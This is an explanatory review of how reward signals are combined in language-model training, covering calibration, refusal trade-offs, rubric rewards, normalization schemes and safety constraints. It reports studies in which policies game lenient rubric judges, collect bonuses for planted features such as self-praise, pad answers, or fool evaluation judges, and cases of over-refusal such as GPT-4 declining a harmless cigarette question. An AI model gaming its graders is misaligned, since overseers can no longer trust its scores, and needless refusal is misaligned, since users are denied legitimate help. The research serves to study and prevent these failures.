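Rewarding only correctness reduced ECE on the training tasks, but again because accuracy rose. On the paragraph questions, accuracy and ECE added up to 100 percent and the AUROC was 0.50, which suggests that the model's stated confidence was near 100 percent for almost every answer. On other tasks, where accuracy rose less, the same training made calibration worse. Someone choosing between the two trained models by accuracy on the paragraph questions would pick the one rewarded only for correctness, which led by 0.9 points.

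The Brier term lowered accuracy only slightly on the training tasks. On other tasks, compared with the correctness reward, it raised accuracy by 2.3 points after training on paragraphs and lowered it by 1.6 points after training on mathematics. Unlike the remedies Leng and colleagues tested, the new reward also made confidence more informative, with an AUROC of 0.69 on the paragraph questions.

One variant lost much more accuracy. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained a model to imitate 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. The resulting model had the best calibration of all, with an ECE of 0.18 on other tasks, but its accuracy on those tasks was only 43.8 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for the model trained with the correctness reward. They suspect that the imitation stage made the model forget other skills, in which case the Brier reward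 didn't cause the drop.

Answers also grew from 92 to 249 tokens on average because the model wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens and its ECE rose only to 0.09.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. This reward also doesn't teach a model to abstain, because a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right, labeled with that confidence, gets a slightly higher reward than no answer. A developer would still have to decide how confident the model must be before showing its answer to a user.

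### Refusing too much

Rewarding harmlessness can make a model too cautious. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* points out that an assistant answering every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless.

An earlier Anthropic project had a milder form of this problem. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful answer, which the researchers then treated as the worse one. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. On ordinary requests, a reward model trained only on harmlessness therefore tended to score the less helpful answer higher.

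Training on both sets largely solved this for the reward models, especially the larger ones, which learned to favor help in some cases and polite refusal in others. The policies still showed a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had collected the harmlessness data by having people choose the worst answer, which explores bad behavior thoroughly but isn't ideal for teaching good behavior.

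Much of the loss was avoidable. In *Constitutional AI*, the team replaced most human judgments of harmlessness with those of a model following written principles. According to a summary by Anthropic (2023), crowdworkers found the resulting assistants both more helpful and more harmless than ones trained with standard RLHF. The assistants were also much less evasive and often explained their refusals.

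OpenAI had similar trouble with GPT-4. An early version refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, on the grounds that smoking is harmful. To correct this, the developers added rewards from GPT-4 classifiers that followed written rules. The classifiers rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing requests known to be safe. The later version answered the cigarette question and added a health warning.

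A model rewarded for refusing at the right time still chooses only between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering problem and refused the more bluntly worded one. Since both sought the same details, o3 was either too permissive with the first or too strict with the second.

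For GPT-5, OpenAI instead judged the safety of the answer itself. The reward multiplies a helpfulness score $h$ by a safety score $s$, each between 0 and 1:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

An answer gets no reward if it is seriously unsafe, however helpful it is, and almost none if it is safe but useless. If the model can't safely do what the user asked, it can still get a good helpfulness score by explaining why and suggesting safe alternatives.

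Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in two models that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers judged answers to 2,000 requests related to illegal behavior, ranging from harmless to malicious. They rated 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the other model's in 30 percent. GPT-5 had a similar lead over o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

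These figures don't directly measure needless refusals. In a separate automatic evaluation of about 9,000 requests, helpfulness rose most on malicious ones, by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scored 1 and a refusal with useful alternatives scored 3, so the gain partly reflects politer and more informative refusals. The gain was small on harmless requests, where needless refusals would show up.

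The product can also reward a slightly unsafe answer. An answer with $h=0.9$ and $s=0.7$ earns 0.63, while a fully safe one with $h=0.6$ earns 0.6. This may be why safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, although Yuan and colleagues found that the new model's unsafe answers were generally less harmful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative and keeps the model's refusals, but steers the model to add explanations and constructive alternatives.

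## Does a rubric of many criteria still hide losses?

A rubric of many criteria can still hide losses. Developers increasingly use rubrics as rewards for open-ended tasks such as medical advice. Each prompt has its own weighted criteria, and a judge marks each one as met or not met, but the model is trained only on the total score. In experiments from 2026, the total rose while judges that didn't see the rubric found the answers less accurate, less relevant and far less concise. However, human experts have preferred some other rubric-trained models overall, and in one case on every quality they graded.

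### From marks to one reward

Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, positive for something desirable and negative for a fault. The judge's mark $g_k$ is 1 if the criterion describes the answer and 0 if not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

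An answer thus earns credit for each desirable feature it has and each listed fault it avoids.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a question about a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives a dose of 780 units (milliequivalents) of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. Suppose one answer recommends the full 780, and another says only to give 150 and explains why. The table shows the points each would earn.

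| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Full dose, strict judge | Full dose, lenient judge | Safe dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains the partial correction | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shows the steps, then notes the lower dose | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Calls the condition severe and advises caution | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
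| Fault: ignores the risk of overcorrection | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

A strict judge scores the safe answer higher, but a lenient judge prefers the dangerous one because it gives credit for two criteria that the answer only half meets. Both judges record that the dangerous answer omits the safe dose, but the policy receives only the overall score of 0.57.

Rubrics can still be better than asking a judge for an overall score. Gunjal and colleagues tested models on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. A model scored 23.9 percent after training on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10, and 35.9 percent when the judge read a rubric before rating. But HealthBench is itself a rubric that mostly rewards responses for what they include, so it can miss some of the same losses.

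### Credit that answers didn't earn

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. In each field, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers against the same rubrics. The panel's scores were not used in training.

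Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92 percent of criteria. The weak judge agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science, and when it erred, it was usually too generous. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8 percent of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4 percent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, also concludes that rubric judges mostly err by accepting too much.

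To see whether policies learned to exploit this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. Then

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

where the sums cover all test questions. If newly credited criteria have a total weight of 100 and the panel unanimously rejects 39 of it, the rate is 39 percent.

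With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. Under the weak medical judge, the rate rose by about as much for larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Even a policy that doesn't exploit the judge would have a rate above zero, because an unreliable judge makes some new mistakes at every checkpoint. The rate can also rise because the policy runs out of easy real improvements, so false credit becomes a larger share of new credit. Other measurements show that the weak judge did limit real progress. In medicine, the weak judge's reward kept rising, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. The model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 percent.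 With the strong judge, the score ended at 31.6 percent.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 undeserved marks by type. In 36 percent, the answer supplied only part of what the criterion required, as in the bicarbonate example. In another 35 percent, the judge credited something the answer didn't state. In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

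Other researchers deliberately introduced the judge's error, which gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight setups, the policy learned to produce the feature, and its score excluding the bonus stalled or fell. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

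Policies found the bonus sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers, which fits the covariance rule. They took as few as 68 steps in that case, and up to 478 when the feature tended to appear in bad answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They give the policy the rubric and have it write answers, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. But the policy also writes these answers to satisfy the rubric, so the method is unlikely to detect faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

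### Faults that the rubric leaves out

A better judge can't mark down a fault that no criterion covers. The panel of three judges compared the medical policy's answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it didn't. The panel also rated each quality from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

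| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. In a comparison of all four policies, overall quality still fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

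Mahmoud and colleagues suspect an imbalance in the rubrics is the cause. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, had 90.2 percent of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or other faults had 8.6 percent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of fault criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent.

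An invented rubric for the question "How long do boiled eggs keep?" shows the effect:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says about a week in the fridge | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Says to refrigerate them within two hours | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Advises leaving the shells on | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Suggests writing the date on the box | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Makes no false statements | 1 | 1 | 0 |
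| Reward | | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The long answer falsely claims that a green ring around the yolk means an egg has gone bad. This lowers its score by 0.1, half as much as the tip about the date adds. Further false statements don't lower the score, and neither does any amount of padding. The last criterion would need a weight above 4, or about 31 percent of the total, for the short answer to win.

But adding penalties doesn't always help. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria for common mistakes from their rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 percent. A language model had written those criteria, and they may have been too vague to catch the mistakes the policy made. *Rubric Dropout* notes that writing a fixed set of penalties for known faults takes extra work. *ClinAlign* (2026) reports that having doctors check the rubrics made policies exploit vague criteria less.

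In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the correctness criteria also did not reveal the problem. The share of these criteria that the answers met rose from 36.2 to 39.1 percent, even though the judges without the rubric found the answers less correct.

This may partly reflect how those judges scored correctness. Their instructions based the score on the number of errors, with 5 points for one or two errors and 1 point for five or more, so a longer answer could score lower than a shorter one even if the same share of its claims were false. They also said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Among answers to the same question, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01). The evidence is therefore stronger for losses of conciseness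 and relevance than for a loss of accuracy per claim, though readers of the longer answers would still see more false claims.

The evidence has other limits. The imbalance is only correlated with the losses, and each setup was trained only once. The panel's marks on single criteria matched those of medical and science experts fairly well, but no people checked the preferences it gave without the rubric. Strong judges can also be fooled. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger evaluation judge.

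On HealthBench questions, the same trained model's scores fell by only 0.42 points for factual correctness and 0.24 points overall. HealthBench puts more weight on faults (22.5 percent), but the model never trained on HealthBench's criteria, so this smaller loss isn't evidence that a balanced rubric protects quality.

### Missing criteria or the sum itself?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in three training runs with another model, Qwen3-4B. The score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user. A trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be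 buried in verbose text. The grader was again a language model, though it agreed with physicians' marks almost as well as physicians agreed with each other.

The researchers measured the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

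They then changed one part of the reward at a time. Adding a heavily weighted criterion for answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the user raised the physician-criteria score from 26.0 to 34.2. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubrics lacked something important. But the score also rose, to 34.9, when they kept every criterion unchanged and gave credit only when a whole group of them held. Summing the criteria was therefore also a problem, because easy points can make up for a missed decision. Lan (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, similarly warns that gains in completeness can hide failures in accuracy, and trains on one group of criteria at a time.

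Neither change brought the score back to 54.1. A policy that wrote answers 42 percent shorter scored only 27.1, so length alone wasn't the cause.

The losses also depended on the task. On four general criteria, including relevance to the user and lack of repetition, scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges without a rubric also preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

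In science, the same two judges disagreed. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model 99 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one 90 percent of the time. They differed on whether the trained model's extra completeness was worth the length. Removing the rubric therefore doesn't produce a neutral verdict, which is a reason to trust the separate ratings from Mahmoud and colleagues more than the panel's overall preference.

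### Judgments by people

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans. Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans the model wrote before and after training for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
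| Meets the requirements better | 77.1% |
| More thorough and robust experiments | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The experts found the trained model's plans more useful but harder to carry out. Plans over 750 words incurred a penalty, so unlimited length alone doesn't explain the added complexity.

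In this case, the reward did cover efficiency, the quality that fell. A plan got credit for a criterion only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, including one about saving cost and effort. But the judge was a copy of the untrained model. It rated the plans as increasingly efficient as training went on, while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated them as less so. The judge failed, so another penalty scored by the same judge might not have helped.

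People without special expertise also preferred a policy trained on criteria written for each prompt. In a small blind test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the policy won 50.7 percent of comparisons, lost 8.7 percent, and tied the rest. The test recorded only overall preferences.

The most favorable result comes from Google's *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), which trained Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulated medical consultations of up to 60 messages. The rubric covered diagnosis, treatment, screening, communication, documentation and conversational style, with separate penalties for dangerous mistakes. Clinicians compared the trained and untrained models on 97 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model in 87.6 percent of cases overall, 90.7 percent for gathering complete information and 75.3 percent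 for an appropriate treatment plan. They also preferred it on everything else they graded. With simulated patients designed to be difficult, the trained model missed about a third fewer warning signs of serious illness.

A broad rubric with safety penalties may have helped, but the starting model was also much stronger than the Qwen models that lost quality. The task was also different, since a doctor learns more about the patient by asking more questions, while adding more facts to a single answer may only make the important advice harder to find.

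## Can training on separate scores prevent the losses?

Training on separate scores has prevented some losses, but the results depend heavily on how researchers combine the scores. Training has to make each answer either more or less likely, so even separate scores are eventually combined into one number. The simplest method adds the scores with fixed weights. Other methods put the scores on a common scale first, require a minimum for some qualities, or train several policies with different priorities.

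### Weighted sums

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a model to answer ambiguous questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked errors in the supervised baseline's answers: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, false or unsupported statements, and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each. The relevance model gives each part of a sentence +1 or −1, the factuality model does the same for each whole sentence, and the completeness model gives the answer a single score. Before the KL penalty, an answer's reward is

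$$R = 0.3\sum_{\text{parts}} r_{\text{rel}} + 0.5\sum_{\text{sentences}} r_{\text{fact}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{comp}}$$

The same annotators also compared whole answers, and Wu and colleagues trained another policy on those overall preferences. It made fewer factual errors than the supervised baseline but more relevance errors. When people checked answers to 200 questions, the policy with three rewards did better than both on every kind of error, though it hardly improved on the baseline's relevance. People preferred the three-reward policy's answers overall in 61 cases and the other policy's in 49. That difference could be chance, but the three-reward policy did no worse in overall preference even though only the other policy was trained on it.

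The table shows what happened when the researchers changed only the weight on relevance. The scores come from the reward models, so they are less trustworthy than the human checks.

| Training | Relevant parts of sentences | Accurate sentences | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| Overall preference | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Three rewards, relevance weight 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
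| Three rewards, relevance weight 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| Three rewards, relevance weight 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

Only the middle relevance weight, 0.3, kept all three qualities at or above the baseline. Completeness fell below the baseline at 0.4, and relevance fell below it at 0.2. The reward formula may explain why such small changes matter. If a policy pads its answer with an accurate but irrelevant two-part sentence, the sentence earns 0.5 points for accuracy and loses the relevance weight once for each part. The padding therefore gains 0.1 points overall at a weight of 0.2 but loses 0.1 at 0.3.

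Wu and colleagues found that the rewards trade off against one another. Relevance rose for the first 250 training steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose. When they removed the relevance reward, the policy copied so much from the passages that its answers were 85 percent longer than the baseline's. Without the factuality reward, 64.0 percent of sentences on the development questions were accurate, compared with 73.5 percent for the baseline.

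Narrow questions also produced better reward models. The completeness model picked the same answer as the annotators 71 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the overall preference model.

Some of the benefit may come from showing the policy where its errors are. In another experiment, toxicity was the only quality in the reward. Scoring it after every sentence, instead of once at the end, lowered toxicity from 0.130 to 0.081. The text stayed almost as fluent as before training, whereas a single score at the end made it noticeably less fluent. The three rewards differed from the one overall preference both in locating errors and in separating qualities, so comparing them can't show how much the separation contributed.

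### Putting the scores on a common scale

A quality's influence on training depends on both its weight and how much its score varies between answers. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely the answer becomes. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rewards in a sum are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 5 and 1, the correlations are 0.98 and 0.20, so the second reward has little influence on training.

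Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Training on the sum of the two raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model rewrote an English sentence in simpler English instead of translating it, and got a readability score of 0.99. When the researchers normalized each reward before adding them, accuracy ended at 0.66 and readability at 0.69. GPT-4o-mini chose this model's translations over the untrained model's 69 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the model trained on the plain sum.

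Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a similar problem within rubrics. They trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts and sorted the criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning, communication style and safety. As the total score rose, the style score stagnated and the score on conciseness criteria fell. They also subtracted from each dimension's score the part that the dimensions before it could predict. The remainder for factual reliability fell too, although it isn't a direct measure of accuracy.

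A rubric's total is an average of its dimension scores, weighted by how much the criteria in each dimension count. A dimension with many criteria therefore dominates. To prevent this, Xia and colleagues normalize each dimension separately within a group of answers and then average the results. If $r_{i,d}$ is answer $i$'s score on dimension $d$, $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that dimension, and the prompt's rubric covers $D$ dimensions, then

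$$R_i=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d}\frac{r_{i,d}-\mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

They normalize $R_i$ again within the group to get the advantage. In the invented example below, content makes up 90 percent of the rubric's weight and style makes up 10 percent.

| Answer | Content | Style | Plain total | Normalized content | Normalized style | Average, $R_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete but rambling | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | +1.22 | −1.22 | 0.00 |
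| Nearly complete and clear | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.00 | +1.22 | +0.61 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.22 | 0.00 | −0.61 |

The rambling answer has the highest plain total, while the new method ranks the clear answer first. Averaging the raw dimension scores would also rank the clear answer first, but it would tie the other two at 0.5 because the style scores vary twice as much as the content scores.

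The next table shows how that difference affected results on Arena-Hard, a chat test in which a language model judges answers against those of a reference model. Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Reward | Best score | Late score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.75 | 61.75 |
| Plain rubric total | 70.79 | 67.41 |
| Raw dimension scores, averaged | 70.82 | 64.76 |
| Half of the criteria removed at random | 72.70 | 69.54 |
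| Normalized dimensions, averaged | 74.25 | 72.46 |

The rubric total rose at almost the same rate with the new method as with the plain total, so slower training doesn't explain the better result. The new method also scored 1.9 to 9.0 points higher than the plain total on two science tests and one medical test. But its answers still became less concise. At step 600 they were 13 percent shorter than with the plain total, but they had grown by 37 percent since step 400, about as fast as the others. The results may also depend on the five dimensions, which the researchers defined by hand.

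### Easy rewards and random criteria

Xia and colleagues adapted their method from NVIDIA's *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which addresses a flaw in how GRPO handles summed rewards. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two answers. If one answer earns both rewards and the other earns neither, GRPO gives them advantages of +0.71 and −0.71. It gives the same advantages if the better answer earns only one reward. Normalizing each reward before adding them gives ±1.41 in the first case and ±0.71 in the second.

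Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics, using one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows DeepSeek-R1-7B's results on AIME, a competition with 30 problems.

| Reward | Correct | Too long |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Plain sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Normalized separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Plain sum, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
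| Normalized separately, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Separate normalization reduced the loss of accuracy but didn't remove it. Models learn to give short answers more easily than correct ones, so in training runs with a smaller model, models trained with either method earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Cutting the weight on length to three quarters or half barely changed how often the 7B model's answers were too long.

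Paying the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Without this condition, a short wrong answer earns 1 point, the same as a long correct one. Combined with separate normalization, the condition raised accuracy to 2.3 points above the original model's, but it also led to more long answers. With the plain sum, accuracy stayed 2.1 points below the original model's. Both differences are small for a test of 30 problems, and on an easier test, MATH, accuracy hardly changed under any of the rewards.

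At each training step, *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the criteria from a prompt's rubric and grades every answer to that prompt on the rest. It doesn't use separate scores. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion gets no credit when that criterion is missing. On average, removing criteria shrinks every answer's lead by the same proportion, which later normalization cancels out, but it also adds noise, especially to leads that depend on a single criterion. If half the criteria are removed, a 4-point lead from one criterion varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, compared with 1 point for the same lead from four criteria. The paper suggests that the extra noise slows the learning of tricks that exploit one criterion, but presents this explanation as an intuition.

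Dropout, which removed half the criteria, raised the score that a stronger judge gave an 8-billion-parameter model late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science. The best scores during training changed much less, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

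The gains were uneven. At the end of medical training, the model met 44.0 percent of the criteria for responding to the user's context with dropout and 31.3 percent without it, but its share for communication was almost the same either way. Dropout also works less well when several criteria cover the same requirement. If a requirement appears three times and each copy has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5 percent of the time. Removing similar criteria as a group improved the results further.

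Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguish the answers lowered the late score in medicine to 27.0 percent, compared with 28.2 percent for ordinary training. This fits the results from separate normalization, which reduces the influence of the scores that vary most. In tests by Xia and colleagues, separate normalization beat dropout on chat and science but was about equal in medicine, where the rubric weights were more even. Nobody has yet reported combining the two methods.

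### Setting a minimum

A developer who cares most about one quality can set a minimum for it instead of a weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this for safety. Annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so they never had to weigh one against the other. The researchers then trained a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ that is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The aim is

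$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c]+d\le 0$$

where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. To solve this, Dai and colleagues maximize $\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c]+d)$ and keep adjusting the multiplier λ. It rises while the policy exceeds the limit, and falls, though never below zero, while the policy is within it. At any moment the policy is training on a weighted sum, but the weight responds to how the policy behaves.

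The limit applies only to the average. If 90 percent of answers have a cost of −1 and the rest have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, so the policy passes with $d$ at zero even though one answer in ten is harmful. Later methods are stricter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires high confidence that the policy meets the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another successor constrains the whole distribution of costs.

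A recent test found that the limit didn't make the model less helpful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compared several trained models with the same supervised baseline:

| Training | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| The paper's own constraint method | 80.7% | 82.1% |

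Rewarding only helpfulness also made the model more harmless, so the two qualities seem to have been positively correlated here. But they conflicted in the data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, so a safety limit could reduce helpfulness more on prompts like theirs.

Brevity and correctness conflict more directly. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for short solutions to grade-school math problems, while setting minimum rates for correct answers and valid formatting. The model got 88.7 percent of the problems right, using 257 tokens on average. When trained with GDPO, which normalizes the scores separately but sets no minimum rates, it averaged 127 tokens but got 76.8 percent right. Accuracy was lower still, at 73.1 percent, when the researchers kept the minimum rates but combined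 the scores before normalizing them rather than after.

Setting a minimum score for training does not guarantee that the model will reach it. In a driving simulation, Girgis and colleagues trained a planning model to stay within the drivable area in at least 99 percent of cases. It reached 92.8 percent on real test scenes, up from 78.9 percent before training, and did worse on harder, synthetic scenes. Training with equal fixed weights and no minimum lowered the rate on the real scenes to 66.1 percent.

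### Choosing from a range of policies

Researchers can also train several policies with different weights and compare them. The Pareto front is the set of policies for which any gain on one quality means a loss on another. Suppose policy A scores 90 for accuracy and 50 for completeness, B scores 80 and 70, C scores 60 and 85, and D scores 75 and 65. D isn't on the front because B beats it on both qualities. A developer who moves from B to D loses on both, while moving from B to C is a trade-off, at least among these four.

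*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explains that maximizing a weighted sum leads to a policy on the front if every weight is positive. If a quality has no weight, the policy may score lower on it than necessary. The exact weights don't always matter as much as they did for Wu and colleagues. In the example, any accuracy weight between 43 and 67 percent selects the policy with scores of 80 and 70.

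Training a policy for each set of weights is expensive with reinforcement learning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended DPO to do it more cheaply. With a weight of $w$ on overall preference and $1-w$ on accuracy, the loss for each pair of answers is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w}\left[\beta\,\Delta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-(1-w)\,\Delta r_{\mathrm{acc}}\right]\right)$$

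Here Δ is the value for the preferred answer minus the value for the other. At the optimum, the term $\beta\,\Delta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals the weighted sum of the two reward differences. In the wedding example, the fuller summary led by 0.29 points in overall preference. If an accuracy model scored it 1 point lower than the accurate summary, equal weights would put it 0.36 points behind, while putting 80 percent of the weight on preference would keep it 0.03 points ahead.

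Zhou and colleagues used Wu and colleagues' data to train policies on overall preference together with relevance, factuality or completeness. These policies reached better combinations of the two scores than reinforcement learning did, and training each one took 9.4 GPU hours, compared with 34 for reinforcement learning. Raising the second score didn't greatly lower overall preference. But the main comparisons plot only two scores at a time, so a policy that scores well on factuality and preference could have lost relevance. Zhou and colleagues also scored the policies with the same reward models that they used to guide training.

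Model merging avoids training a new policy for every set of weights. An earlier method called Rewarded Soup trains one model per quality and then averages their parameters according to the user's weights. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, use a small example to show how this can miss the best result. Imagine a model with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

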